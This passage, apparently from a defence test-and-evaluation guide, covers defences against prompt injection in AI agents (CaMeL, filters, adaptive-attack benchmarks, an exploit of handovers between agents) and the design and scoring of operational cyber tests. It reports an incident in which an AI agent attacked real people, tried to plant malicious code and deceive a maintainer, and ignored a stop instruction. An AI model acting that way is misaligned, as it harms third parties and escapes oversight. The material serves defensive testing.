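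The agent in this design gets a reference number and a short summary instead of raw confidential data, and the trusted program inserts the real data when it carries out the approved action. Ma and Schmid tested the design with GPT-4o-mini, a small older model, on AgentDojo, a collection of tool-using tasks with planted attacks. The share of attacks that succeeded fell from 31.5% to 0.6%, while completion of ordinary tasks fell from 70.1% to 60.8%. Ma and Schmid do not claim that every permitted action is what the user wanted. If the policy allows the assistant to write to any partner agency, it may still write to the wrong one.

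### Keeping hostile text away from the plan

CaMeL, which Google DeepMind published in 2025, uses two language models and an interpreter, a program that runs code step by step. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) describes it clearly. Suppose an analyst asks the coastal assistant to send today's list of fast boats to the harbour agency's duty officer.

1. A privileged model reads the analyst's request, but none of the reports, and writes a short program: get the reports, extract the fast boats, send the list.
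2. The interpreter runs the program. It passes the reports to a quarantined model, which has no tools and can only return values such as ships' names.
3. The interpreter labels each value with its source and with who may read it.
4. Before each use of a tool, the interpreter checks those labels against the programme's rules. It might refuse to send the list to an address that came from a report, for example.

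A hostile sentence in a report can give the quarantined model a false ship's name, but it cannot add a step to the plan. The drawback is that the privileged model must plan without seeing the data. If the analyst asks the assistant to do whatever the harbour agency's latest email requests, the privileged model cannot write a useful plan.

According to a summary in *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025), CaMeL stops nearly all the attacks in AgentDojo at comparable task performance. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, including one of CaMeL's designers, found a larger drop in performance in *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026), which tested CaMeL in systems where a coordinating agent hands work to specialised ones. On a set of multi-step professional tasks, CaMeL lowered the success rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest.

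They measured attacks on a version of AgentDojo that they had divided among several agents, with 949 attack cases for each model.

| Model | Ordinary tasks completed without CaMeL | Attack success without CaMeL | Attack success with CaMeL in each agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 78.4% | 36.1% | 0.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.3% | 24.6% | 0.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 27.8% | 2.1% | 0.0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 69.1% | 1.5% | 0.0% |
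| GPT-5.5 | 86.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

CaMeL made a large difference for GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Flash Lite probably resisted attacks only because it failed at most tasks, hostile or not. GPT-5.5 resisted every attack without CaMeL, but Peters-Gill and colleagues warn against treating that as general robustness, because the benchmark's attacks do not adapt. Zero successes in 949 cases is also consistent with a true attack success rate of up to 0.4%. The team ran CaMeL without rules about where data may go, so the results cover how well it protects the plan but not the label checks in step 4.

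The few attacks that got through all exploited the handover between agents. One agent read planted text and returned it as data, as CaMeL intends. The coordinating agent then copied that data into its message to the next agent, which treated the whole message as a trusted instruction. Securing each agent separately had not protected the messages between them. Peters-Gill and colleagues fixed this by giving agents separate channels for instructions and data, and having the interpreter keep anything that came from a tool out of the instruction channel. No attack then succeeded, but usefulness on the professional tasks fell by another 3.2 points on average.

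CaMeL checks its rules as each tool runs, so an agent may do a lot of work before the system blocks it. Software by Nikolaou and colleagues checks the plan before any tool runs. It converts the plan into a diagram of every path the program could take, then searches for one that breaks a rule, such as "never disconnect a computer without the incident team's approval". If it finds one, it describes the path to the model, which can try to write a better plan. The diagram simplifies loops, so the check sometimes rejects a safe plan, but this wastes little work because no tool has run yet.

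### How well filters work

Ma, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AutoDojo*, compared ten defences, including filters and designs that restrict an agent's actions. Their attacker did not know which defence was in place and learned only whether each attack succeeded. Between attempts, another language model rewrote the planted text, for six rounds in all. With GPT-4o-mini as the target, these were the success rates:

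| Defence | How it works | Fixed attack | Adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| PIGuard | Filter | 0.0% | 28.0% |
| ProtectAI | Filter | 7.2% | 15.4% |
| DataFilter | Filter | 12.6% | 33.4% |
| DRIFT | Restricts actions, partly by a model's judgement | 2.6% | 6.4% |

PIGuard blocked every fixed attack, but more than a quarter of the adaptive attacks got past it. PIGuard and ProtectAI also removed harmless text that the agents needed, which cut completion of ordinary tasks by a quarter to a half on every model. CaMeL was the most effective defence overall, but it reduced usefulness the most on four of the five models. Progent, which allows only the tool calls that the user's request seems to need, reduced usefulness by at most 7 points and held the success rate of adaptive attacks on GPT-4o-mini to 7.7%. For many programmes, Progent may be a better choice than CaMeL. ROPE also did well and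 reduced usefulness by at most 7 points, but some of the researchers who ran these tests also developed it.

The attack's success also depended on how the user worded the request. Against PIGuard, the adaptive attack succeeded 17.3% of the time when the request named the action and all its details, and 54.2% of the time when the request left the choice of action to outside text, such as a to-do list on a web page. In the second case, the planted text can pass for another item on the list, so it doesn't need to look like an instruction to the model. Analysts can therefore reduce the risk by naming the action and its details in their requests.

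Ma and colleagues' main tests used small, inexpensive models, and stronger ones resist more attacks unaided. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) reports on a public competition in which 464 people made 272,000 attempts against 13 frontier models. Every model failed at least sometimes, with success rates from 0.5% to 8.5%. Half a percent sounds safe until the attacker can keep trying. If attempts were independent, 200 of them would give a

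1 − 0.995²⁰⁰ ≈ 63%

chance of at least one success. Real attempts aren't independent, and most attackers are less skilled than the contestants, but anyone with a marine radio can make 200 broadcasts.

Filters on a model's output may hold up better than filters on its input. In *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026), output filtering prevented any leaks in 15,000 attacks. Every defence that relied on the model eventually failed, the strongest after about 250 rounds. The attacker in those tests typed directly to the model. EchoLeak got past an output filter that did not recognise one format, so the result is encouraging only where it is possible to list every way data might leave. A filter is a useful layer because it catches crude attacks and can alert the security team, but it should not be the only safeguard between untrusted text and a powerful tool.

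### Military use and test guidance

In the first 24 hours of Operation Epic Fury, US Central Command used Claude to generate and rank roughly 1,000 targets, according to Kane and Chaudhry. The Pentagon's January 2026 strategy requires it to adopt frontier models within 30 days of their release and establishes a board that can waive testing requirements not set by law. In May, the department increased the number of suppliers cleared for its most highly classified networks from one to eight. Kane and Chaudhry argue that the department's capacity to evaluate models has not kept up.

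Army Cyber Command appears to be moving more gradually. According to *ARCYBER expanding use of AI agents for network operations* (2026), it trains agents in a sandbox, an isolated practice environment, before letting them work on the Army's network, where people check their work. Its commander, Lieutenant General Christopher Eubank, said that the command treats each agent like a human operator with limited permissions and that so far none had strayed. He plans to loosen the limits as the agents learn. Each time the limits change, so does what a misled agent could do, and earlier test results would no longer apply to the system in use.

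DoD Manual 5000.101 excludes generative AI, so programmes need other guidance on testing language-model assistants and agents. The control overlays that NIST is preparing should help a programme choose controls, but the programme must still test whether its assistant obeys instructions planted in the text it reads.

Public competitions can supply realistic attacks for that purpose. The company Gray Swan runs one that it built with the UK AI Security Institute, its American counterpart and several model developers. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) lists rounds up to August 2026, with scenarios in which attackers plant text to make an agent leak private data, destroy files or spend money. A good result there is evidence about the model but provides little evidence about an assistant with different tools and permissions, so the programme has to attack its own installation too. Those attacks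 should adapt to the defences, and testers should record how many ordinary tasks the assistant still completes.

### The coastal assistant

The coastal assistant is easier to protect because its job is narrow. Like CaMeL's quarantined model, it can read reports and return a summary without tools. A conventional program decides which reports it reads and where the summary goes, so a malicious instruction in a ship's name cannot make it search the image store or write to anyone. The analysts' screens show the summary as plain text, with no links or images to load. The assistant's server can connect only to the report store and those screens.

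Analysts may want the assistant to do more, such as ask a partner agency about a vessel. The programme could let the assistant draft the question while the analyst picks the recipient from a fixed list. The sending software would then transmit exactly the text the analyst approved.

Hostile text can still make the summary wrong. A smuggler might broadcast a message that leads the assistant to leave out one boat. The analysts would then never look at that boat, even though no data leaked and no tool did anything wrong. CaMeL does not prevent this either, because its rules control where a value may go, not whether it is true.

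The ship model's labels should therefore go straight to the analysts' screens as well as to the assistant. A simple program can also compare the vessels in the reports with those in the summary and display any that are missing. This won't catch a summary that mentions a vessel but wrongly describes it as harmless, so analysts need to be able to open the original report from the summary, and testers need to check whether they do so during a busy shift.

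## Designing the operational test

An operational test of the coastal system needs drones, boats, clear weather and time from analysts who have other work, so testers can rarely repeat one. A poor plan can waste the whole test, for example if it covers a ship model that the fleet will replace before anyone reads the results.

### What the plan must contain

The Pentagon's *Cyber Operational Test and Evaluation Guidebook* (2025) covers what a test plan for any defence system needs: the architecture, threats, defenders and mission tasks. DoD Manual 5000.101 adds requirements specific to learned models. Together they give the coastal programme seven things to write down.

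| Item | What the coastal plan should state |
|---|---|
| Architecture | Every route by which pictures, labels and text reach a model, including maintenance laptops |
| Threats | What access the attackers start with, how long they have and what they know about the defences |
| Defenders | Who watches the network and the detector's queue on each shift, and whether they know the test dates |
| Mission tasks | What analysts must achieve, such as reporting a fast boat within ten minutes on a busy night |
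| Independent test dataset | Who holds it, who labelled it and which conditions it covers |
| Model version | The exact model files, training data and detector threshold |
| Retraining | Whether the ship model trains during the test, and on what |

The mission-based risk assessment supplies a first list of threats. The plan has to add how much the attackers know about the defences.

The guidebook has only one checklist question on AI, and joint guidance for developmental and operational testers does not seem to have replaced the guidebook. The Department of War's newer manual on cyber testing covers only developmental testing. The Navy's operational test force, OPTEVFOR, updated its *Cyber Survivability Test and Evaluation Handbook* (2025), but the listed changes are a post-test section, business rules, and updated language and references. A programme itself therefore has to combine the general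 cyber guidance with the AI manual.

The manual excludes generative AI, but the programme can apply the same headings to the assistant. "Model version" then covers the version of the rented model, the standing instructions the programme gives it and the sources it can read. The contract should stop the provider from changing the model during the test.

### Fixing the model version

The manual requires the plan to state when a model trains and to track changes to it through data and model versions. Suppose the coastal test runs from 20 May to 10 June and the drones receive a new ship model on 1 June. About half the results would then come from each model, and both halves might be too small to support a conclusion.

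The programme should freeze the model for most of the test. Testers record the hash of every model file, including the compressed version on the drones, along with the detector's threshold and a snapshot of the training data. They also need to keep the files themselves, because the Department of Defense warns that training repeatedly on the same data can produce different models. A programme that loses the tested file therefore cannot count on recreating it by retraining.

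Testing whether poisoned pictures would get through the retraining job requires a separate exercise on a copy of the pipeline, because a frozen model is not retrained. Testers insert altered pictures, run the job immediately and examine the resulting model. Since training varies from run to run, they should train several models on the altered pictures and several on clean ones before attributing any difference to the poisoning.

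Freezing the model makes the results clear, but they soon go out of date. The Department of Defense's guidebook on developmental testing lists rapid configuration changes among the reasons evaluators struggle to generalise from particular tests. The test plan should therefore state which parts the programme can repeat automatically on the June model, such as replaying recorded pictures, and which need boats and analysts.

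### Building the independent test dataset

The manual requires the programme manager and the test organisations to appoint a trusted agent to help develop and maintain the test datasets. A team working with video could obey the rule against shared records and still defeat its purpose. A drone that processes ten pictures a second produces hundreds of nearly identical pictures of the same boat. If a program divides these pictures at random, the training and test sets have no file in common, but the training set contains a near-copy of almost every test picture. The trusted agent should divide the data by boat and by day, so that every picture of a given boat is in only one of the two sets.

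The labels need to be independent too, or one stolen labelling password could corrupt both sets. Different people should label the test data and use harbour records or boarding reports to settle doubtful cases.

The dataset must allow for spurious or erroneous inputs as well as unfamiliar conditions. For the ship model, these might include a type of boat new to that coast, a salt-covered lens and a picture with missing packets. The manual suggests judging whether the data is adequate by how much it differs from the training data and whether it contains the combinations of features that occur in operation.

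The second check is easy to do with a grid. Six types of vessel, four light conditions and three sea states make 72 combinations, and the trusted agent counts the pictures in each. A dataset with thousands of pictures may have none of fast boats at dusk in a rough sea, and a smuggler could choose to sail in those conditions.

Synthetic pictures can fill some of the gaps, and the manual allows them as long as the plan clearly separates real from synthetic data. But if the developer and the testers use the same image generator, the model may recognise that generator's quirks, such as the way it draws a wake. Even a small set of real pictures of the same rare boats gives some check on this.

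The manual also expects the dataset to grow. If it changes every month, a higher score could come from a better model or from easier pictures. The trusted agent can keep part of the dataset fixed for comparing versions of the model and report the score on new pictures separately.

### Switching layers on and off

To find out whether defences interact, testers have to measure them in different combinations. For example, four of the coastal system's layers are adversarial training, the input detector, the gateway that cleans pictures by saving them again, and the radar check. Each can be on or off, which gives 2⁴ = 16 combinations.

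Some layers are hard to switch off for a test. Turning off adversarial training means using a second ship model, trained on the same pictures without it. According to the manual, testers should seek access to training data, models and training methods through the contract, and this comparison is a good reason to insist on it. Nobody should remove the login checks from a live server. Testers can instead use a white card, a simulated event such as giving the attacking team a password it did not obtain itself.

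If 16 combinations are too many, testers can run only eight, such as those with an even number of layers turned on.

| Run | Adversarial training | Detector | Gateway | Radar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Off | Off | Off | Off |
| 2 | On | On | Off | Off |
| 3 | On | Off | On | Off |
| 4 | On | Off | Off | On |
| 5 | Off | On | On | Off |
| 6 | Off | On | Off | On |
| 7 | Off | Off | On | On |
| 8 | On | On | On | On |

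Each layer is on in four runs and off in four, so testers can estimate its average effect, assuming that interactions among three layers are small. The detector and the gateway are in the same state (both on or both off) only in runs 1, 4, 5 and 8, and the same is true of adversarial training and radar. If the results show an interaction between the layers in one of these pairs, testers cannot tell from the eight runs which pair caused it. They also cannot separate the interaction between training and the detector from the one between the gateway and radar, or the interaction between training and the gateway from the one between the detector and radar.

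Testers can usually settle a suspicion about one pair of defences, such as the detector and the gateway, with two more runs. Training and radar are on in both run 4, which has neither the detector nor the gateway, and run 8, which has both. Testers then repeat run 8 once with only the gateway off and once with only the detector off. They should also repeat run 4 or run 8 unchanged on the same day as the new runs, in case the weather or the attackers' skill has changed since the first round.

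Testers can run all 16 combinations cheaply on recorded camera and radar data, then fly only the combinations whose results look suspicious. A replay leaves out the analysts and any delay on the live link, so it cannot replace the flights entirely. Testers should also measure false alarms and accuracy on ordinary boats in every combination, because otherwise a detector that rejects every picture would look like the best defence.

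### One pair worked through

Suppose testers measure how often a painted deck fools the system, with training and radar held constant. These figures are invented.

| | Gateway off | Gateway on |
|---|---|---|
| Detector off | 60% | 30% |
| Detector on | 20% | 25% |

The detector alone cuts attack success to a third of its original level, and the gateway alone cuts it to half. If their effects were independent, the two together would give

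60% × (20 ÷ 60) × (30 ÷ 60) = 10%.

The measured figure is 25%, two and a half times as high. It is also higher than the figure for the detector alone, so on these numbers adding the gateway made the attack easier.

Overlap or interference between the defences can raise the result above 10%. Defences overlap when they stop the same clumsy attacks and miss the same good ones. Overlap alone cannot raise the result above 20%, because every attack that the detector stops by itself would still fail with the gateway added. A true rate above 20% therefore means that one defence is interfering with the other. For example, the gateway's compression might remove the fine detail that the detector relies on, while leaving enough of the pattern to fool the ship model.

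If the layers overlap, the programme should look for a layer that uses different evidence. If one layer interferes with another, the programme can move the detector ahead of the gateway. The detector would then examine a different picture from the one the model receives, so testers would have to rerun the four combinations.

The analysis should compare ratios, as above. Standard statistical software often adds and subtracts effects by default, which would predict a success rate of 20 + 30 − 60 = −10% for this pair.

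With 100 trials in each combination, the 95% range for the ratio of measured to expected success is about 1.3 to 4.6, which excludes 1, so the defences are not independent. But the test has not established interference, because the true difference behind the measured 20% and 25% could be anywhere from a fall of about 7 percentage points to a rise of about 17. Testers would need about 1,100 trials in each combination to have an 80% chance of detecting a true rise of 5 points.

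Testers can detect interference between the gateway and the detector with much less testing by replaying the same pictures through all four combinations. They look for pictures that the detector stops when it works alone but misses when the gateway is on. If a picture gives this result every time they replay it, they have proof of interference and an example for the engineers to study. They still need the larger sample to estimate how often interference happens.

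### How many trials are enough

Testers often want to report that an attack never succeeded. If each attempt has the same chance *p* of success and the attempts are independent, the chance that *n* attempts all fail is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With *p* = 5% and 59 attempts,

0.95⁵⁹ ≈ 4.8%.

A system against which attacks truly succeed 5% of the time or more has less than a one in twenty chance of getting through 59 trials without a successful attack. Testers therefore say that no successes in 59 trials supports an attack success rate below 5% with 95% confidence.

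| Trials, all without a successful attack | Rate that the result supports, with 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 10 | Below 26% |
| 20 | Below 14% |
| 59 | Below 5% |
| 299 | Below 1% |

If one attack succeeds, testers need many more trials, 93 to support a success rate below 5% and 473 to support one below 1%. They have to choose the number before they start, because extending a failed test until it passes makes a weak system more likely to pass.

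The same arithmetic applies to the model's ordinary mistakes. If only 20 of the 1,000 pictures in an independent dataset show fast boats, a model that gets all 20 right may still miss up to 14% of fast boats.

Trials must also be independent. Suppose a drone passes over the same painted boat ten times on each of six flights and the pattern never works. If the light and the sea hardly change during a flight, testers learn little more from ten passes than from one. At worst, they have six independent trials instead of 60, which supports only the claim that the pattern's success rate is below 39%. They would learn more from the same amount of flying if they used six boats with different patterns and flew over each on several days.

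All these figures assume that attempts are independent and have the same chance of success. That assumption fails for an adaptive attacker, who learns from failure and so has a better chance on the sixtieth attempt than on the first. The attacker also chooses what to try. If one pattern in 1,000 fools the system every time, a test of 59 randomly chosen patterns has a 94% chance of missing it, and the result would then support a success rate below 5%. An attacker who finds the pattern on a copy of the model will use only that one and succeed every time.

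For adaptive attacks, a fairer unit of testing is the whole campaign, in which a team with stated knowledge and a fixed amount of time tries to get through by any permitted route. If three separate teams all fail, the result supports only the claim that similar teams would succeed less than 63% of the time, and running 59 campaigns would be too expensive. The plan should instead record the hours, number of queries and access behind each result, along with the best attack found. "Two people with the model file and three weeks found no working pattern" is more useful than a percentage based on 59 weak attempts.

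The need to adapt attacks also affects the on-off runs. An attack designed against the detector alone may fail against the detector and gateway together because no one adapted it. The team needs the same amount of time to adapt to each combination. It also learns as it goes, so the combinations it attacks last will look weaker than they are. Using separate teams or randomising the order reduces that bias. A sensible compromise is to compare all the combinations using a fixed set of attacks, then adapt attacks only to the complete system and one or two suspicious pairs of defences.

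### Recording inside encrypted channels

To explain a wrong label, testers need to know what the camera captured, what reached the model and what the analyst's screen displayed. Encryption hides much of this from a recorder on the network. A proxy that decrypts the traffic would let the recorder read it, but the testers would then be measuring a different system from the one intended for the field.

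Recording works better at the two ends, before encryption and after decryption. When the drone sends a picture, it stores the picture's hash and the time, and the server stores the hash of what it receives. Matching hashes show that the picture arrived unchanged. A separate recorder on the network can log the size and timing of the encrypted messages without holding any key. All the clocks have to agree, or testers may match an attack with the wrong alarm.

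Hashes also save space. At ten pictures a second, a ten-hour flight produces 360,000 pictures. At 2 megabytes each, they would take up 720 gigabytes, while their 32-byte hashes would take up about 12 megabytes. The drone can keep full copies of a random sample and of every picture in a planned attack. It should hold these records until it lands, because sending them by radio would change the traffic that testers are trying to measure.

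Storing recordings on board creates a new risk, because anyone who recovers a crashed drone could read them. The programme can prevent this by giving the drone a public key to encrypt the recordings and keeping the matching private key ashore, so that the drone holds no key that can decrypt them.

Some encryption software can also save the key for each session, which is convenient in a laboratory because engineers can decrypt a recorded connection later. Anyone who steals the saved keys can do the same. Testers should therefore use this feature only on a replica with invented data, and check that it has been removed from the software on the real drones. They should also run part of the test with the recorders off, to see whether recording slows the system or changes its answers.

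### Protecting the test data

The developer should deliver the model to the testers, who run it on their own machines, so that the developer never receives the independent dataset. If the developer has the pictures even briefly, no one can later prove that they stayed out of the next training set. The trusted agent should hold the encryption key and log every use.

Scores also leak information. A developer who submits a new model each month and keeps whichever scores best gradually fits the model to the test, even without seeing the pictures. Testers can limit this by reporting results for each class of vessel instead of each picture, and by keeping part of the dataset unused until the final test.

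In the coastal system, test data is most likely to leak through automatic retraining. During the test, the drones photograph the painted boats and upload the pictures to the image store, where the retraining job collects them at the end of the month. The June model will then have been trained on boats that were supposed to be new to it. The plan should require that every picture taken during a test be marked and kept out of the store until the trusted agent releases it.

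A rented assistant poses a similar difficulty, because its provider receives every test question. The contract should forbid the provider from keeping the questions or training on them, and testers should write new attack texts for the next round anyway. Records of successful attacks need the strictest protection, because a file describing a deck pattern that worked would save a smuggler weeks of work.

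### Containing the test

Some attacks can spread beyond the test. A ship-recognition model trained on poisoned pictures could reach the operational fleet through the normal update route, so the copied pipeline should sign its models with a test key that operational drones reject. If testers broadcast a ship name containing hostile text by radio, another agency's assistant might read it, so they should feed the text into the receiver by cable. They should also give partner agencies a contact who can confirm that a suspicious boat is part of an exercise.

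Containment is harder when an AI agent carries out the attacks or is itself under test. The *Incident Report* from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) describes a case in July 2026, when the institute ran a cybersecurity challenge 122 times with seven models. It had given the models internet access so that they could download tools, and had switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse. In 10 of the runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two.

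In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project and to deceive the project's maintainer into approving it. The maintainer refused, and the institute found no resulting harm. Staff stopped all the runs within an hour of the first alert, but the behaviour had begun three days earlier. The alert came from the institute's general security monitoring, because nobody had set up live monitoring of the runs.

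A small trial can miss a fairly common failure. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) counts nine affected runs among the 43 with Mythos 5, or about 21%. At that rate, a trial of ten independent runs would have had roughly a 10% chance of containing no affected runs. The actual runs were not fully independent, since later agents found and used accounts that an earlier one had left behind.

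The institute then ran simulated replays, described in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026). It inserted up to 16 pieces of information into the model's summary of its earlier work, indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise. Mythos 5 continued the attack in every sample, although when asked separately it usually said that doing so would harm a real person. When a section told it not to attack, it still continued in 3 of 25 samples. Järviniemi and colleagues note that such limits would often appear in the system's or user's instructions, where a model might obey them more reliably. Even so, written rules are a poor way to contain a model, and its answers to questions about its conduct are weak evidence of what it will do during a long task.

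They also warn that a model may justify its actions with false reasoning, such as deciding that a real target is simulated, and that this can mislead a monitor. Monitors should therefore check an agent's network activity as well as its stated reasons. *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) concludes that test environments must prevent harm whether or not models behave as expected.

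*Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that UK AISI paused its highest-risk cyber tests and completed three changes: tighter control of internet access, monitoring while tests run, and a review of how it designs tests and their environments. Most testing resumed around the start of October. The review matters because mistakes in some of the July instructions led agents to infer that the task had no permitted solution. A person should solve each task by the intended route before an agent attempts it.

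A test environment that is meant to be offline may still be connected to the internet. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to outside systems. The models had been told that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had left them connected. Anthropic's first search, of about 141,000 transcripts, missed a set of tests that also had internet access, which included the fourth case. Before each event, testers should therefore run a simple program inside the test environment that tries to reach outside addresses, and start only if every attempt fails.

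Complete isolation makes a test less realistic. Insurance Journal's *AI Firms Debate Putting Cyber Tests Online After Model Hacks* (2026) quotes Dan Lahav, head of the testing company Irregular, who argues that measuring a model's abilities requires conditions close to the real threat. Lahav has an interest in the question, since OpenAI names Irregular as the partner whose misconfigured tests let models reach the internet, but the argument is reasonable. A model may also behave differently if it recognises a simulation. Järviniemi and colleagues excluded GPT-6 Astra from the replays for that reason.

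Testers can make much of the test realistic without an open internet connection. If agents need software tools, testers can give them a read-only copy of the download sites, so the agents can fetch files but not post anything. Simulated websites and mail servers can stand in for the people an attacker might try to deceive. If a task needs a live outside service, the plan should name the service, list the permitted actions and explain why a copy would not do.

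Australian government guidance, *Securing AI testing environments* (2026), cautions against relying solely on prompts or a model's built-in safeguards. It recommends short-lived credentials that operators can revoke quickly, and rehearsals of the emergency shutdown. The coastal team should rehearse with a running agent and time how long the agent takes to stop. An agent that sends one request a second can send 3,600 in an hour, so a shutdown is too slow if it depends on finding the right administrator at a weekend.

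## Running the test and scoring its results

An operational cyber test starts with the cooperative assessment, which finds weaknesses. In the adversarial assessment that follows, the attacking team exploits some of them. If testing stops after the cooperative stage, the testers have a list of flaws but don't know whether any of them would let a smuggler land a cargo.

### The cooperative assessment

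OPTEVFOR, the Navy's test force, requires full access to the system at this stage and help from engineers who know it. The force's attackers work in four steps, which might go like this on the coastal system.

1. *Reconnaissance.* Testers compare the network diagram with the equipment in the room and find a maintenance laptop that the diagram omits.
2. *Scanning.* A program checks every machine for open connections and outdated software, and finds an old web service on the gateway that receives pictures from the shore cameras.
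3. *Exploitation.* Testers use a flaw in that service to take control of the gateway.
4. *Post-exploitation.* From the gateway, they try to alter a picture before the ship model on the ground server labels it, and check whether the input detector reacts.

Defenders watch the test without blocking anything, because if they cut the testers off at the gateway, nobody would learn whether the altered picture fools the model. They write down what they noticed, when, and what they would have done, and the testers later compare these notes with their own log. The notes are good evidence of what the defenders can see, but they don't reliably show how the defenders would respond, because someone who writes "call the administrator" may need an hour to reach the administrator at night.

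Testers should also develop their adaptive attacks on the models at this stage, because they have the model file, the detector's settings and an engineer to answer questions. In the adversarial assessment, the team may have only a few nights.

Some equipment may be too dangerous to attack. Under OPTEVFOR's rules, nobody may scan, touch or address an item that the proper authority has declared off-limits. Valid reasons include risk to life, permanent damage and disruption of real operations, but not a lack of spare parts. If an item is off-limits, the programme must find another way to assess it, and the test plan may have to list a limitation. A less strict label, "no effect/no strike", lets testers pass through a component, such as a partner agency's server, without making it a target. If the coastal programme declared its image store off-limits and provided no copy, the test could provide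 no evidence about poisoning.

OPTEVFOR prefers to run both stages on the same equipment. When the cooperative stage takes place in a laboratory, the team has to spend part of the adversarial stage checking that the weaknesses found there also exist on the real system. Laboratory testing can also miss weaknesses that exist only in the field.

### The adversarial assessment

The team uses what it has learned to write storyboards, which are scripts for attacks that could affect the mission. OPTEVFOR's storyboards cover three kinds of attacker: an outsider, a "nearsider" (roughly, someone close to the equipment but without an account) and an insider. On the coast, these could be a hacker hired by a smuggler, a visitor in the server building and a dishonest labeller.

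On a test night, the analysts work an ordinary shift. A few fast boats hired by the testers cross the area among the usual traffic, and the analysts must report each one within ten minutes. The attacking team tries to hide the boats. The defenders may now do whatever they would do in service, including disconnecting machines and restoring backups.

Defenders should not know which nights include an attack, because they would watch the screens more closely than usual and the measured detection times would be too short. Some nights should have no attack, so that testers can learn how many boats the analysts miss and how many harmless events the defenders block in normal operation.

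Testers may observe milder effects than a real enemy could cause, because OPTEVFOR's team does not carry out destructive attacks and may act out only some of the possible attacks. A test report should therefore separate what happened from what the testers infer. For example, "The feed stopped for four minutes, and the same access would have let us erase the server" contains an observation followed by an inference.

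Programmes sometimes combine cooperative and adversarial work in one event, known as purple team testing. The Department of War tells developmental testers to keep the two from disrupting each other. For instance, a cooperative scan could set off an alarm that occupies the defenders for an hour while the adversarial team breaks in elsewhere, which would make the measured detection time unusable.

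### What to record

The Pentagon's cyber guidebook lists the required data separately for each stage. OPTEVFOR must deliver the data to DOT&E within 30 days of the event. For the coastal system, a minimum record would contain the following.

| | Cooperative assessment | Adversarial assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | Access and documents the testers had | Type of attacker, prior knowledge, any granted access |
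| Attack | Each weakness, how testers exploited it and what access it gave | Each step, with its time, route and result |
| Defence | What people and tools noticed, and the intended response | Times of detection, diagnosis, response and recovery |
| Mission | Tasks that the weakness could disrupt | Tasks completed, delayed or failed, and any workaround |

This is enough to explain how an intruder got onto a server, but not why the ship model called a fast boat a fishing vessel. For every picture in an attack, testers also need

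- the picture as the model received it
- the model's label and its confidence in each class
- the hash of the model file that was running
- the detector's score, its threshold and its decision
- what the analyst's screen showed and what the analyst did.

For the assistant, the equivalent record includes the reports it read, its standing instructions, the summary it wrote and any actions it attempted, including those the system refused. The Department of Defense's *DT&E of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) lists "cognitive instrumentation" among its test methods. In practice, this means recording what the software perceived and decided as well as what the vehicle did.

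Confidence values reveal attacks that almost succeeded. Suppose an altered picture lowers the model's confidence in "fast boat" from 97% to 52%. The label is still correct, so a tester who logged only labels would see no effect, but a slightly better attack would probably have changed the label.

Detector scores let testers try other thresholds without repeating the flights. Suppose the threshold is 0.80 and five successful attacks scored 0.42, 0.71, 0.74, 0.76 and 0.78. A threshold of 0.70 would have caught four of them, and testers can use the log from the quiet nights to count the extra false alarms it would have caused. This is a reason to test the lower threshold, but it doesn't prove that the threshold works, because an attacker who knew about it would aim for a score below it.

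### Scoring 20 attempts

In this invented example, the team makes 20 attempts to hide a fast boat. Each time, it tries to break into the ground network and alter pictures from a shore camera before the ship model labels them. Twelve attempts get into the network, eight reach the model's input and five change its output. The analysts catch three of those five in time, so two attempts affect the mission.

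| Step | Attempts that succeed | Share of those that reached this step | 95% interval for that share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enter the network | 12 of 20 | 60% | 36–81% |
| Reach the model's input | 8 of 12 | 67% | 35–90% |
| Change the model's output | 5 of 8 | 63% | 24–91% |
| Get past the analysts | 2 of 5 | 40% | 5–85% |

The overall rate is the product of the four shares:

12/20 × 8/12 × 5/8 × 2/5 = 2/20 = 10%.

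If two of 20 attempts succeed, the 95% interval for the success rate runs from about 1% to 32%. Two or more successes would happen only 2.5% of the time if the true rate were 1.2%, as would two or fewer if it were 31.7%. The test therefore can't distinguish a system that fails against one attack in 80 from one that fails against nearly one in three. The calculation also treats the attempts as independent, which they aren't if the team learns from its failures.

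The results for individual steps are useful mainly for showing where attacks stop, and they can mislead people deciding what to buy. Four attempts entered the network but never reached the model's input. A new firewall that stopped exactly those four would cut the rate of entry from 60% to 40%. That would look like a large improvement, but two boats would still get through.

Testers must define success at each step before they start. An analyst who corrects the label after 14 minutes has noticed the error but missed the ten-minute limit, so the attempt still affected the mission. The results for painted decks need a separate table, because the paint reaches the model's input without entering the network. Adding ten painted boats to the 20 attempts would make the network look harder to enter than it is.

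### White cards

A white card can grant the attackers access they did not gain on their own. It can also simulate damage. For example, a tester can tell the analysts to treat a camera as broken instead of breaking it.

Granted access lets testers test later layers they might otherwise never reach. If the firewall stops every attempt, the test doesn't show how well the detector or the analysts would perform, and they will be needed if the firewall has a flaw. But an attempt that starts with granted access doesn't test the layers it skips, so testers should score it only from the point where the access began.

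Suppose the testers grant network access to four of the eight attempts that failed to enter. Three of the four then reach the model's input, two change its output and one affects the mission. The entry rate is still 12 in 20, and the success rate for attacks from outside is still 2 in 20, because the network stopped all four attempts before the testers let them in. Counting the four as entries would wrongly raise the entry rate to 16 in 20, or 80%, and counting the one that affected the mission as an ordinary success would wrongly raise the overall success rate to 3 in 20, or 15%.

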